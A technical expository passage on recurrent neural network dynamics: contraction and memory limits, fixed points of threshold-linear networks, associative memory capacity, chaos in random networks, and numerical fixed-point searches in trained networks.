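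Failing the norm test does not prove that a network has several attractors, because the test depends on how distance is measured. For the triangular matrix, weighting differences in the second unit ten times as heavily as those in the first reduces the entry 2 to 0.2 and the norm to 0.61, so a tanh network with this matrix contracts in the weighted distance. In ordinary distance, a deviation can grow at first, but after t steps it is at most 10 × 0.61ᵗ times its initial size.

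One can calculate such a rescaling from |W|, the matrix of the weights' absolute values. If the spectral radius of |W| is below 1, the series v = 1 + |W|1 + |W|²1 + …, where 1 is the vector of ones, converges to a positive vector. This vector satisfies |W|v = v − 1, so every entry of |W|v is smaller than the corresponding entry of v. If we measure the distance between two states by dividing the absolute difference in each unit by that unit's entry in v and taking the largest result, each tanh update shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor. For the triangular matrix, v is (10, 2) and the factor is 0.9, which is a worse rate than 0.61 but requires no search. The test can still reject networks that do contract, because taking absolute values removes any cancellation between positive and negative weights.

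### What contraction costs

A network that contracts under every input cannot store even one bit indefinitely. It would have to represent 1 and 0 as two different states, and every later step shrinks the distance between them.

Miller and Hardt turn this into a bound on memory. Suppose that the zero state stays at zero without input, that one input moves the state by at most B, and that each update contracts distances by a factor λ. The state then never gets further than B/(1 − λ) from zero. Now start a second copy at zero and feed it only the last k inputs. The gap between the two copies is at most λᵏB/(1 − λ), and this is below a tolerance ε when

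k ≥ ln(B/((1 − λ)ε)) / ln(1/λ).

For B = 1, λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, k is 66, so a feed-forward network that takes the last 66 inputs can reproduce the state to within 0.01, however long the sequence is. At λ = 0.99, the window grows to 917. Miller and Hardt prove a similar result for training. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, gradient descent on the truncated model ends up with nearly the same weights as gradient descent on the full one, and the window needed grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps.

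They also tested how enforcing stability affects performance on four tasks. They trained single-layer networks without constraints, then retrained them, moving the weights back into the stable range after every update. Plain recurrent networks performed about as well with the constraint as without it. Their perplexity on a word-prediction benchmark, where lower is better, went from 146.7 to 143.5, and their scores for music modelling and for labelling words in travel queries did not change. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which use gates to control what information they keep, performed worse with the constraint. Their perplexity rose from 95.7 to 113.2, and their error on character prediction from 1.4 to 1.9 bits per character.

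Part of that loss probably comes from how strict the LSTM condition is. It depends on the largest value the forget gate can reach, where the forget gate controls how much of the old memory is kept. If that value is 0.9, the absolute values of the recurrent weights into each unit of the gate must add up to less than 0.01. Miller and Hardt also kept the settings they had tuned for the unconstrained models, which put the stable models at a disadvantage.

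They argue that the gap is illusory, because the unconstrained LSTMs were already stable on real text over blocks of roughly 80 to 100 steps. They tested this by using gradient ascent to search for pairs of states that would separate. A search can miss such pairs, so the result doesn't guarantee stability. It also doesn't explain why the constrained LSTMs predicted text worse.

They conjecture from these results that feed-forward networks can always approximate recurrent networks trained in practice. The pulse-memory networks of Ceni, Ashwin and Livi are not contracting, because they have several stable states without input. Yet if pulses arrive independently, a feed-forward network that sees only the last few hundred steps would still give the right answer almost every time, because longer gaps between pulses are rare. The networks of Li and colleagues are not contracting either, because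 they have many stable loops under one recorded input. The conjecture may therefore hold for typical inputs, but it cannot support a guarantee for every input and starting state.

Forgetting is sometimes exactly what a designer wants. A program that estimates the unmeasured state of a machine from its sensors has to start from a guess, and the effect of that guess should disappear. For such uses it is convenient to build contraction into the architecture, so that no step of training can destroy it. A simple way to do this for a tanh network is to train an unrestricted matrix V and use

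W = V(I + VᵀV)^(−1/2)

as the weight matrix. If V stretches some direction by σ, W stretches it by σ/√(1 + σ²), which is below 1 for every σ. Any V that training produces gives a contracting network.

Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester took this approach much further in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021). Within one update of such a network, the activations of a layer depend on one another, so the network solves an equation to find them. The name refers to this equation, not to the long-run fixed point. A formula converts any list of real numbers into weights for which the equation has a solution and the network contracts, so ordinary gradient descent can train it without corrections. Training also adjusts the distance in which the network contracts, so the class includes every stable linear system, including the triangular one with norm 2.118, and can approximate contracting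 nonlinear systems. The designer can also limit how strongly the output reacts to a change in the input. Revay, Wang and Manchester tested these networks on benchmarks for modelling nonlinear systems from data, and used them to design state estimators and controllers with guaranteed stability. The limit on memory remains because these networks still contract.

### Reading fixed points from a wiring graph

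Some circuits have several attractors and asymmetric connections, and yet theorems about them still begin from the weights. In a threshold-linear network, which neuroscientists use as a simple model of a brain circuit, the activity xᵢ of neuron i changes continuously according to

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + [Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ]₊,

where [·]₊ replaces negative values by zero. In continuous time, a fixed point is stable if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts.

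The fixed-point equation becomes linear once we know which neurons are active at the fixed point, a set called its support. We can therefore find every fixed point by solving the linear system for each possible support, then checking that the active neurons have positive activity and that the others receive no positive net input. *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks* (Curto, Geneson and Morrison, 2018) studies networks whose connections are all inhibitory. Barring exact coincidences among the weights, such a network of n neurons has at most one fixed point per support, an odd number of fixed points in total, and at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ stable ones. Checking every support means solving about a million small linear systems for 20 neurons and about 10¹⁵ for 50, so a shortcut would be useful.

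Carina Curto, Katherine Morrison and their collaborators found shortcuts for networks with only two connection strengths. A directed graph specifies the wiring. The weight from neuron j to neuron i is −1 + ε if the graph has an edge from j to i, and −1 − δ if it does not. Both ε and δ must be positive, with ε below δ/(1 + δ). Every connection is therefore inhibitory, and the inhibition is weaker where the graph has an edge. All neurons receive the same positive input θ.

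One of their rules concerns any set of neurons in which each member receives exactly d edges from the other members. The rule states that such a set is the support of a fixed point if and only if no neuron outside it receives more than d edges from it. The proof takes a few lines. Let the set have m members, and give them all the same activity a. The fixed-point equation for a member is

θ = a[1 + (m − 1)(1 + δ) − d(ε + δ)].

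An outside neuron that receives k edges from the set has the net input θ − a[m(1 + δ) − k(ε + δ)]. Substituting for θ gives

a[(k − d)(ε + δ) − δ].

This is negative when k is at most d, so the outside neuron stays silent. When k is d + 1 or more, it is at least aε, so the outside neuron becomes active and the fixed point does not exist. The values of ε, δ and θ do not affect the answer.

In *Core motifs predict dynamic attractors in combinatorial threshold-linear networks*, Parmelee, Moore and colleagues (2022) apply such rules to a graph with four neurons. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle (1→2→3→1), and neuron 3 also sends an edge to neuron 4. Each neuron in the cycle receives one edge from within the cycle, and neuron 4 receives only one edge from it, so {1, 2, 3} is the support of a fixed point. {4} is also a support, because neuron 4 sends no edges. Other rules exclude every remaining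 set except {1, 2, 3, 4}, which must be a support because the number of fixed points is odd.

The fixed point at neuron 4 is stable, and the one on the cycle is provably unstable. Simulations are needed to find out what happens near an unstable fixed point. With ε = 0.25, δ = 0.5 and θ = 1, runs that start near the fixed point on the cycle converge to a limit cycle in which neurons 1, 2 and 3 peak in turn. Runs that start near the fixed point with all four neurons active converge either to that limit cycle or to the fixed point at neuron 4, so the starting fixed point is on the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

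The link between unstable fixed points and limit cycles is not a theorem. Parmelee and colleagues call a subgraph a core motif if its network, taken alone, has a single fixed point, at which all its neurons are active. They hypothesize that each attractor of the full network corresponds to a core motif whose fixed point still exists in the full network. The hypothesis held with few exceptions on a large family of five-neuron graphs, but it does not specify the kind of attractor. In one of their nine-neuron networks, one three-neuron core motif corresponds to a limit cycle and another to a chaotic attractor.

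For some graphs, the activity provably does not settle. According to *Diverse mean-field dynamics of clustered, inhibition-stabilized Hawkes networks via combinatorial threshold-linear networks* (2025), a network has no stable fixed points if no pair of neurons has edges in both directions and every neuron has at least one outgoing edge. Total activity is bounded, so the network must have an attractor on which activity keeps changing. A network with a symmetric graph, by contrast, always converges to a stable fixed point.

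Even for fixed points, the graph is not always sufficient once a network has five neurons. Curto and colleagues prove that the graph determines every support in networks of up to four neurons. With five, some graphs have a four-neuron support only if ε² + εδ − δ² is negative, which means ε must be less than about 0.618δ. At δ = 0.5, this condition holds for ε = 0.25 and fails for ε = 0.32. Both values are allowed, so a moderate change in connection strength removes a fixed point without changing the graph.

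Stability has been even harder. A clique is a set of neurons with edges in both directions between every pair. It supports a stable fixed point if no outside neuron receives edges from all of its members. Researchers conjectured that these networks have no other stable fixed points, and no exception was known as of the 2025 paper on Hawkes networks. Geneson (2026) constructs one in *A six-neuron counterexample to the target-free clique conjecture*. His graph has 19 of the 30 possible edges, so it is not a clique, but for δ = 1.16ε and small enough ε the network has a stable fixed point with all six neurons active.

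Geneson also proves the conjecture for n neurons whenever ε is at most δ/(δ + n − 2). At δ = 0.5 and n = 100, this limit is about 0.005. Outside that range, a list of cliques may be incomplete, except for certain classes of graph, such as symmetric ones.

With arbitrary inhibitory weights, a stable group of active neurons can contain a smaller group that also supports a fixed point, even in a network of three neurons. *Stable non-minimal fixed points of threshold-linear networks* (Geneson, 2025) gives weights for which neuron 2 can be active alone or all three neurons can be active together, and both states are stable. The larger state is barely stable. Based on the paper's characteristic polynomial, the slowest-decaying deviations rotate with a period of about 40 time units and take about 680 to shrink by a factor of e, so an observer could easily mistake them for a limit cycle.

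These theorems apply to designed or idealised circuits, not to networks with thousands of different trained weights. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam, 2026) notes that engineers have used the theorems to build counters and gait controllers by hand. Only part of the theory carries over to networks whose neurons communicate by discrete spikes, and only when the average activity of clusters of neurons follows the threshold-linear equations. In that case, the stable fixed points become states where the network stays for a while before random fluctuations move it out. Ramavarapu and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for the spiking networks they train.

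## Estimating the behaviour of large random networks

Proving how a network will behave from its weights requires special structure, such as symmetry or weak connections, which most large networks lack. Physicists instead treat the weights, or the memories that determine them, as randomly drawn and calculate what nearly all such networks have in common. Size helps because each unit sums thousands of inputs, and the sum has predictable statistics even when the individual inputs are unpredictable.

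Results for large random networks describe typical networks. They can predict the share of units that a network recalls wrongly, or how quickly its activity becomes uncorrelated with its past activity, but not which units will be wrong or what state the network will be in at step 500. They apply to a trained network only as far as its weights resemble a random draw.

### How many patterns fit

To store P random patterns of +1 and −1 in a network of N on-off units, Hopfield set the weights to

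wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ ξᵢ(k) ξⱼ(k),

where ξᵢ(k) is the value of unit i in pattern k. When the network is in pattern 1, the input to unit i is the correct value ξᵢ(1) plus interference from the other patterns. This interference is a sum of roughly PN random signs divided by N, so it is close to Gaussian, with variance α = P/N. It flips the unit if it has the wrong sign and exceeds 1 in size. At α = 0.1 that happens to about 0.08 per cent of units, and at α = 0.2 to about 1.3 per cent.

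Each wrong unit then disturbs the others. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in 1985 where this process ends, using the replica method, a powerful but non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. In their solution, the share of correct units minus the share of wrong ones is erf(y), where erf is the error function and y solves

√(2α) = erf(y)/y − (2/√π) e^(−y²).

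The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.525, at y = 1.51. For small α the equation has two positive solutions, and the larger one describes the memory. As α grows the two solutions approach each other, and at α ≈ 0.138 they merge and vanish, much as a memory of the one-unit network does when it meets an unstable fixed point. Just below this limit only about 1.6 per cent of units are wrong. Beyond it all the memories fail together, because every pattern is subject to the same interference. The energy function still ensures that the network settles, but in states that are not close to any stored pattern. A network of 1,000 units can therefore hold about 138 random patterns, and it loses all of them if many more are stored.

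This limit comes from Hopfield's rule for choosing the weights. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns could be made fixed points if the weights were chosen freely, and for random on-off patterns the answer is 2N. Each unit has about N incoming weights, which must give its input the right sign in all P patterns. For P random sign conditions on N weights, the probability that a solution exists is exactly one half at P = 2N, and for large N it drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around that point. The 2N bound allows inputs arbitrarily close to zero. If each input must clear zero by one standard deviation of the input that a random state would produce, Gardner's formula gives only 0.52N patterns.

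Dense associative memories exceed 2N by giving up pairwise weights. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield proposed in 2016 the energy

E = −Σₖ F(Σᵢ ξᵢ(k) sᵢ),

where F is a rapidly growing function. With F(x) = x² this is the classical network, apart from constants. With F(x) = xⁿ, a matching pattern contributes far more than the many patterns that match slightly by chance, and the capacity grows as Nⁿ⁻¹. For nearly error-free recall in a network of 100 units, the estimate is about 11 patterns at n = 2 and about 360 at n = 3. An exponential F allows exponentially many. But the network then needs connections that join three or more units at once, or a hidden unit for every memory, so its size grows with the number of patterns.

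### Fixed patterns that are not stable

Gardner's method counts fixed points but does not determine whether nearby states return to them. In *Dynamical stability for dense patterns in attractor neural networks*, Cohen and Lengyel (2025) study whether they do, for units with graded activity and patterns in which no unit is completely silent. They choose the smallest weights that make every pattern a fixed point. With P patterns and N units, the roughly N weights into each unit must satisfy P equations, so the capacity is one pattern per unit.

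Stored patterns become unstable at a load below the network's capacity. In simulations with 128 to 512 units, nearly all the patterns were stable up to a critical load, and nearly all were unstable above it. According to the theory, this happens because the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the Jacobian contains a term proportional to √(α/(1 − α)), which grows without limit as the load α approaches 1.

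With some activation functions, stored patterns are unstable however few the network stores. Suppose a unit's activity is its input raised to the power n, or zero if the input is negative. Increasing every activity at a fixed point by 1 per cent raises every input by 1 per cent, which drives the activities towards values about n per cent higher. If n exceeds 1, the deviation grows and the pattern is unstable. Cohen and Lengyel find substantial stability only for activation functions that are close to linear above their threshold. Their formula for the critical load is approximate, because the theory assumes that the Jacobian's entries are independent when they are not, and it can fail badly near the boundary where stability disappears. The formula also applies only to small deviations, so it does not estimate the size of the basins.

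A network can also store movements. Aguilera and De Martino (2026), in *Storing Infinite Dynamical Attractors in Nonreciprocal Associative Neural Networks*, group random patterns into pairs and choose asymmetric weights that rotate the state from one pattern of a pair towards the other. A rotation angle of zero gives ordinary fixed points and the classical limit of 0.138. If all pairs rotate by the same nonzero angle, the stored attractors become limit cycles and the capacity falls far below this limit. This happens because a unit's past activity feeds back to it through all the other stored pairs, and equal angles make these feedback signals add up.

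When the angles are random, the echoes cancel, and a fixed point stored among cycles of random frequencies survives up to about 0.27 patterns per unit, roughly twice the classical limit. However, cycles that rotate by more than about 0.32π cannot be stored at all. Aguilera and De Martino also stored a chaotic attractor with a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.032, built from four patterns whose coupling they found with a genetic algorithm. Simulations matched the predicted load at which recall fails. Because this network is chaotic by design, its designers know which attractor to expect.

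### The transition to chaos

Random weights with no stored patterns can produce chaos without any design. In 1988 Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers studied N units that follow

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ).

The first term makes each unit decay towards zero, and the second adds the outputs of the other units. The weights Jᵢⱼ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N, so g sets their scale. Because Jᵢⱼ and Jⱼᵢ are independent, the weights are not symmetric and the energy argument does not apply.

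Their mean-field theory replaces the N coupled equations with one. The input to a unit is a sum of many small, nearly independent terms, so for large N it behaves like a Gaussian random signal η(t):

dx/dt = −x + η(t), with ⟨η(t) η(t+τ)⟩ = g² ⟨tanh(x(t)) tanh(x(t+τ))⟩.

The angle brackets denote an average over units. The left side of the second equation describes how strongly the input at one time resembles the input a time τ later, and the right side describes the same for the units' outputs. The two sides must agree because the units' outputs are also their inputs. Solving the theory means finding a signal that has the same statistics after passing through a unit.

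The silent state, x = 0, is a solution, and it is the only steady one when g is below 1. Each unit smooths its input η, so the variance of x is at most the variance of η. The variance of η is g²⟨tanh²(x)⟩, which is at most g²⟨x²⟩ because |tanh(x)| ≤ |x|. Therefore ⟨x²⟩ ≤ g²⟨x²⟩, so ⟨x²⟩ must be zero when g is below 1.

When g is above 1, the silent state is unstable. The eigenvalues of J are spread evenly over a disc of radius g, and small deviations from silence grow along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have real part above 1. At g = 1.1, about 1.6 per cent of the eigenvalues meet this condition. The theory then has a new solution in which activity fluctuates for ever and gradually loses its correlation with its past. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers found that, in the limit of infinite size, the largest Lyapunov exponent of this solution is positive for every g above 1. Near the transition,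 the exponent grows in proportion to (g − 1)², so halving g − 1 makes nearby trajectories separate at a quarter of the rate.

The 1988 paper only summarised the derivation, which *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) reconstructs in full. *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (Crisanti and Sompolinsky, 2018) derives the general stability conditions that the earlier method could not supply. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) calculates all the Lyapunov exponents for networks of large size N and confirms that the number of positive exponents, which is the number of directions in which small errors grow, is proportional to N.

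The same variance argument applies to networks that update in discrete steps, which explains why scaling a random matrix to a spectral radius below 1 is a useful rule for echo state networks. The spectral norm of a large random matrix is about 2g, so the norm test for contraction guarantees convergence only for g below 0.5. For g between 0.5 and 1, the variance argument gives reason to expect a large random network to converge, but the norm test cannot confirm that a particular network will.

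The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the activation function never exceeds x. If it does, the variance argument fails. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) describes such networks in which a chaotic attractor exists at values of g below 1, alongside the stable silent state. A test that starts from small activity would miss the chaotic attractor. The second assumption is that the weights are independent. *From Chaos to Coherence* (2025) finds that correlations among weights that form closed loops of three or more connections can suppress chaos and lead to oscillations or rest. An analyst who measures only the variance of the weights can therefore predict the wrong kind of attractor.

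### Unstable fixed points multiply

The transition also changes the number of fixed points. Wainrib and Touboul (2012), in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, estimated their average number with the Kac–Rice formula, which counts the solutions of a random equation by integrating over all states. The integrand contains the absolute determinant of the Jacobian. Close to g = 1 all fixed points lie near zero, so they replaced this determinant with its value at zero. Its logarithm is a sum over eigenvalues, and averaging over the disc of radius g gives, per unit,

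c(g) = ln g + ½(1/g² − 1) ≈ (g − 1)².

The average number of fixed points is then about exp(N c(g)). For g = 1.1, this is about 5,000 when N = 1,000 and about 10³⁷ when N = 10,000. Most are saddles, which attract in some directions and repel in others. Since the Lyapunov exponent also grows as (g − 1)², Wainrib and Touboul suggest that chaos arises as the state moves from one saddle to the next.

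Their rate is uncertain because the slopes of tanh at the fixed points fall short of 1 by an amount of the same order as g − 1, so replacing the determinant can change the rate as much as g − 1 does. *Consequences of Dale's law on the stability-complexity relationship of random neural networks* (2019) calls the method an approximation scheme. Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth (2025), in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks*, determined the number and distribution of the fixed points analytically, including far from the transition. In the newer work, the number still grows exponentially, but the simple match between its growth rate and the Lyapunov exponent is less certain.

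The average number of fixed points across networks can also be far from the number in a typical network. If one network in a thousand had a million fixed points and the rest had ten, the average would be about 1,010, though no network would have close to that many. Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), in *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, therefore calculate the typical number. The units in their model have no upper limit on activity and mostly inhibit one another. The transition occurs when the standard deviation of the weights, before scaling by network size, passes √2. At that point half the units are active and the silent ones send no signal, so the effective weight scale is again 1.

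Above √2, the typical number of fixed points grows exponentially with N, though more slowly than the average. The gap was small over the range examined. None of the fixed points is stable, but each is unstable in only a small fraction of directions. At a standard deviation of 2.5, fewer than 4 per cent of eigenvalues have positive real parts. Searches in networks of up to 200 units agreed fairly well with these predictions.

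It is less clear how the saddles guide the chaos. Yang and colleagues find that the chaotic attractor lies inside the small region that the fixed points occupy. For the 1988 type of network, *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022) finds that the fixed points lie at a different distance from the origin than the trajectories do, although nearby fixed points still partly attract the state. The two results don't contradict each other because the models differ, but a list of fixed points alone would not locate the attractor in both models.

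Wang and Huang (2024), in *How high dimensional neural dynamics are confined in phase space*, calculate the density of slow points at each distance from a typical fixed point. Just above g = 1, slow points fill a band of distances with sharp edges and are slightly less dense in the middle. From about g = 1.63, the density forms a single arch. Wang and Huang call their result semi-rigorous.

### Noise, input and the size of the sample

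All this applies to networks without changing input. Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2026), in *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks*, add independent noise to every unit. If D(τ) is the average product of a unit's activity at two times τ apart, and time is in units of the decay time, their mean-field equation is

D(τ) − D″(τ) = g² C(τ) + G(τ).

Here C(τ) and G(τ) are the corresponding averages for the units' outputs and the noise, and the second derivative, D″, comes from the smoothing. Without noise, G is zero and the equation is equivalent to the 1988 theory.

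Noise weakens the feedback by pushing the units away from zero, where tanh is steepest. Earlier studies reviewed by Mato and colleagues found that white noise shifts the onset of chaos to larger g, and that periodic input can suppress chaos to a degree that depends on its frequency. In an intermediate regime between order and chaos, some small differences grow at a typical moment, but two copies of the network that receive the same noise still converge in the long run. A random input that stays constant in time does not produce this regime. Unstable Jacobian eigenvalues at one moment and chaos under zero input are therefore both weak evidence that an input-driven network is chaotic.

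The simulations by Mato and colleagues also show how far individual networks can differ from the ensemble. For activation functions that keep growing almost linearly, they drew five weight matrices and recorded 200 final states for each. The share of variance along the main direction of activity ranged from 22 to nearly 100 per cent in networks of 4,000 units, and from 17 to 49 per cent in networks of 12,000. In some of the 4,000-unit networks, but none of the larger ones, the final states formed two compact groups. Wainrib and Touboul estimate that even near the ordinary transition, finite size blurs the threshold over a range of about 1/√N, or 0.1 for a network of 100 units.

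### From random weights towards trained ones

Training gives weights structure that depends on the task. For example, the results for independent random weights cannot be used to locate the four memories of a network trained to hold two signs, because the variance of the weights contains no information about the task.

Francesca Mastrogiuseppe and Srdjan Ostojic partly bridge this gap in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017). Their weight matrix adds a structured part of low rank to the random part of scale g. In the simplest case, the structured weight from unit j to unit i is mᵢnⱼ/N, so two lists of N numbers describe all N² weights. Unit i then receives the structured input mᵢκ, where

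κ = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

is one number shared by the whole network.

If there is no random part, every mᵢ is 1 or −1, and nᵢ = w mᵢ, then xᵢ = mᵢκ at a fixed point and the formula for κ becomes κ = w tanh(κ). Substituting h = tanh(κ) gives h = tanh(wh), the fixed-point equation of the one-unit network. With w = 2, a network of 10,000 such units therefore has the same three fixed points as that single unit and stores one bit.

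The random part scatters the activities around mᵢκ. While this scatter is constant in time, the theory replaces the equation with

κ = w ⟨tanh(κ + √Δ z)⟩, Δ = g² ⟨tanh²(κ + √Δ z)⟩,

where z is a standard Gaussian number and Δ is the variance of the scatter. Scatter moves units onto the flat parts of tanh, so a larger g generally requires a larger w to keep the memory. At still larger g the scatter itself becomes chaotic. Because κ averages over all units, it can stay near a positive or negative value even so, and the network then holds a bit while its individual units fluctuate unpredictably. For some parameters the theory contains several chaotic solutions. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic judged from simulations which of them are stable, without a formal stability analysis.

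The connection is only partial because it requires the structured part of the weights to be independent of the random part. Gradient training violates this condition, since each change to the weights depends on the random weights already there. Structure of higher rank also adds more shared numbers like κ, and their equations can themselves have cycles or chaos. In *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026) study networks with many low-rank parts, one per task, and find that interference between the tasks can produce chaotic fluctuations. The journal's reviewers called the evidence solid but questioned whether the activity is truly chaotic.

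Some theories now include learning. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a random network that slowly learns a readout, which feeds back into the network. The growing feedback moves the network from chaos to a stable state. Simulations agree with the predicted course once the theory allows for different onset times in different networks. The random recurrent weights stay fixed throughout, and a theory in which they are also learned remains future work.

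Another approach uses the specific weight matrix instead of averaging over it. According to Mato and colleagues, A. J. Wakhloo's *Solution of a chaotic neural network at fixed connectivity* (2026) derives the correlations between units for one given draw of the weights. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026) uses a related result to calculate the correlation between two units from single-unit statistics and the effective connections between them. In a large random network, the correlations have the same form as in a linear network with the same weights and independent noise. The strength of the noise and of each unit's response can be calculated using mean-field theory. An analyst who has the weights of a chaotic random network can therefore estimate which units tend to be active together, even though the trajectory is unpredictable beyond a short time. The calculation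 assumes that the matrix is a typical random draw.

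## Finding the fixed points of a trained network

Theories of random networks predict averages over many networks. To explain what one trained network does, an analyst needs its fixed points, and for most architectures no formula gives them. Analysts usually find them with a numerical search introduced in Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2013).

### Searching for states that barely move

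Running a network until it comes to rest finds only stable fixed points. Saddles need a different method. Sussillo and Barak hold the input at some value x and minimise

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²,

which is half the squared distance that one update moves the state. It is zero at every fixed point, stable or unstable, and positive everywhere else. Their own networks run in continuous time, where the state's rate of change replaces F(h, x) − h. The procedure has five steps:

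1. Run the trained network on its task, record the states it visits and pick some of them at random as starting states.
2. Choose the input to hold constant.
3. From each starting state, reduce q with an optimiser until it stops falling or drops below a chosen tolerance.
4. Merge results that nearly coincide. Count those with q at the limit of numerical precision as fixed points, and those with a small but larger q as slow points.
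5. Compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at each point.

Minimising q can lead to a different fixed point from the one the network reaches when run from the same state. In the one-unit network with w = 2 and b = 0, a state that starts at 0.3 rises to the memory at 0.958. But q has a local peak at h = 0.44, between this memory and the unstable fixed point at 0, so minimising q from 0.3 leads to 0. Starting states near a basin boundary are therefore useful for finding saddles.

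The input to use when searching for fixed points depends on the task. If the input comes in brief pulses and the analyst wants to know what the network remembers between them, zero is the natural choice. If the input stays on, the analyst should hold it at its actual value. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, each set by a different constant input. With the input held on, they found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. None of these fixed points exists when the input is off.

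In discrete time, the absolute value of an eigenvalue determines whether a small deviation decays or grows. A complex eigenvalue with angle θ also rotates the deviation, with a period of 2π/θ steps. The pair of tanh units in the first section spirals away from zero, taking about 10.7 steps per turn. In continuous time, the real part gives the rate of growth or decay and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Each of the 51 fixed points in the sine-wave network had two unstable directions, and the imaginary part of their eigenvalues agreed closely with the required frequency, even though the oscillations stay far from the fixed points.

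The Jacobian can also be informative at a slow point h*. If the state is a small distance d away, one update changes d by

[F(h*, x) − h*] + (J − I)d,

plus terms of order d². The bracket is a constant drift. If the drift is much smaller than the second term at distances where the d² terms are still negligible, the network behaves there almost as it would near a fixed point. Golub and Sussillo's *FixedPointFinder* (2018) provides the search as a software package.

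### A three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a network of 1,000 tanh units that performs a three-bit version of the pulse-memory task studied by Ceni, Ashwin and Livi. Each of its three outputs must hold the sign (+1 or −1) of the last pulse on the matching input, so the network needs eight memories. As in the two-bit networks, training changed the recurrent dynamics only through the feedback from the readout.

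Sussillo and Barak recorded the network during all 24 transitions that flip one bit, then ran the search from 600 of the recorded states, with zero input and a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰. The search found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are stable and correspond to the eight memories. Another 16 are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. The remaining two have four unstable directions each, and Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for them.

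The saddles explain how the network switches between memories. A saddle's stable directions draw in states from a large region, and its unstable direction then sends them to one memory or another, depending on which side of the saddle they are on. The states that converge to the saddle form a boundary between two basins, and a pulse flips a bit if it pushes the state across this boundary. If this is right, a pulse of the right size should leave the state close to the saddle. Sussillo and Barak tested this on the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by raising the pulse size in small increments from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectories passed closer to the saddle, until the state switched to the new memory.

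The list of 26 is incomplete, as a simple count shows. Each fixed point counts as +1 if it has an even number of unstable directions and −1 if it has an odd number. In a continuous-time tanh network with no fixed point exactly at a bifurcation, these values must add up to 1. This is because scaling all the weights down far enough leaves a single stable fixed point, for a total of 1, and as the weights are scaled back up, bifurcations add or remove fixed points only in combinations that leave the total unchanged. A fold, for example, creates one fixed point of each sign. The reported points add up to 8 − 16 + 2 = −6, so the search must have missed at least seven fixed points with an even number of unstable directions, or merged some that lie close together.

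For comparison, three separate one-unit memories would have 27 fixed points. Eight would be stable, 12 would have one unstable direction, six would have two, and one would have three, so the alternating sum is 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1. In the trained network, the search found no points with two unstable directions. Such points may have little effect on single-bit switches, but they could matter when pulses arrive on two inputs at once.

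### What the search can miss or invent

Because the starting states come from recorded runs, the search can miss fixed points in regions those runs never visit. If an analyst records the one-unit network only while it holds the positive memory, gradual minimisation of q leads to 0.958 or 0 and never to −0.958. An input outside the recorded set could push the network to −0.958. More starting states help only if they cover new regions, and practice varies widely. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six starting states for each rhythm, all close to the network's average activity during that rhythm. This may be enough to find a nearby fixed point, but it cannot rule out others elsewhere.

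The opposite error is to report a fixed point where none exists. In the one-unit network with w = 2, holding the input 0.0001 above the threshold of 0.533 removes the negative memory, but q still has a minimum of about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ near where the memory was. Several published searches accept any point with q below 10⁻⁸, so they would count this minimum as a fixed point even though the state passes through the region in about 370 steps. At that tolerance, the same error occurs for any vanished memory of this network that delays the state by more than about 220 steps.

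A loose tolerance can also make one fixed point look like many. At w = 1 and zero input, the one-unit network has a single fixed point at 0, but each update moves a nearby state by only about h³/3. Every state between −0.075 and 0.075 therefore has q below 10⁻⁸. A search that stops as soon as it reaches the tolerance would return a row of apparent fixed points, which could be mistaken for a memory of a continuous quantity.

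The eigenvalues of J can help detect both errors. At a minimum of q, the gradient (J − I)ᵀ(F(h, x) − h) is zero, so if the state still moves there, J must have an eigenvalue of exactly 1. A candidate with an eigenvalue near 1 could therefore be a slow point, a real fixed point close to a bifurcation or part of a continuous memory. If J − I is far from singular, a true fixed point probably lies nearby, no farther away than roughly the candidate's speed divided by the smallest singular value of J − I. Near 0.958, where the slope is 0.17, a candidate with q = 10⁻⁸ is within about 0.00017 of the real fixed point.

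A tolerance is easier to judge when converted to a speed. A value of 10⁻⁸ means that the state moves by 0.00014 per step, which is negligible over 50 steps but might not be over 10,000. Comparing studies also requires checking the formula, since *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* leaves out the factor ½. Repeating the search at several tolerances is worthwhile too. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) did this and found similar results each time.

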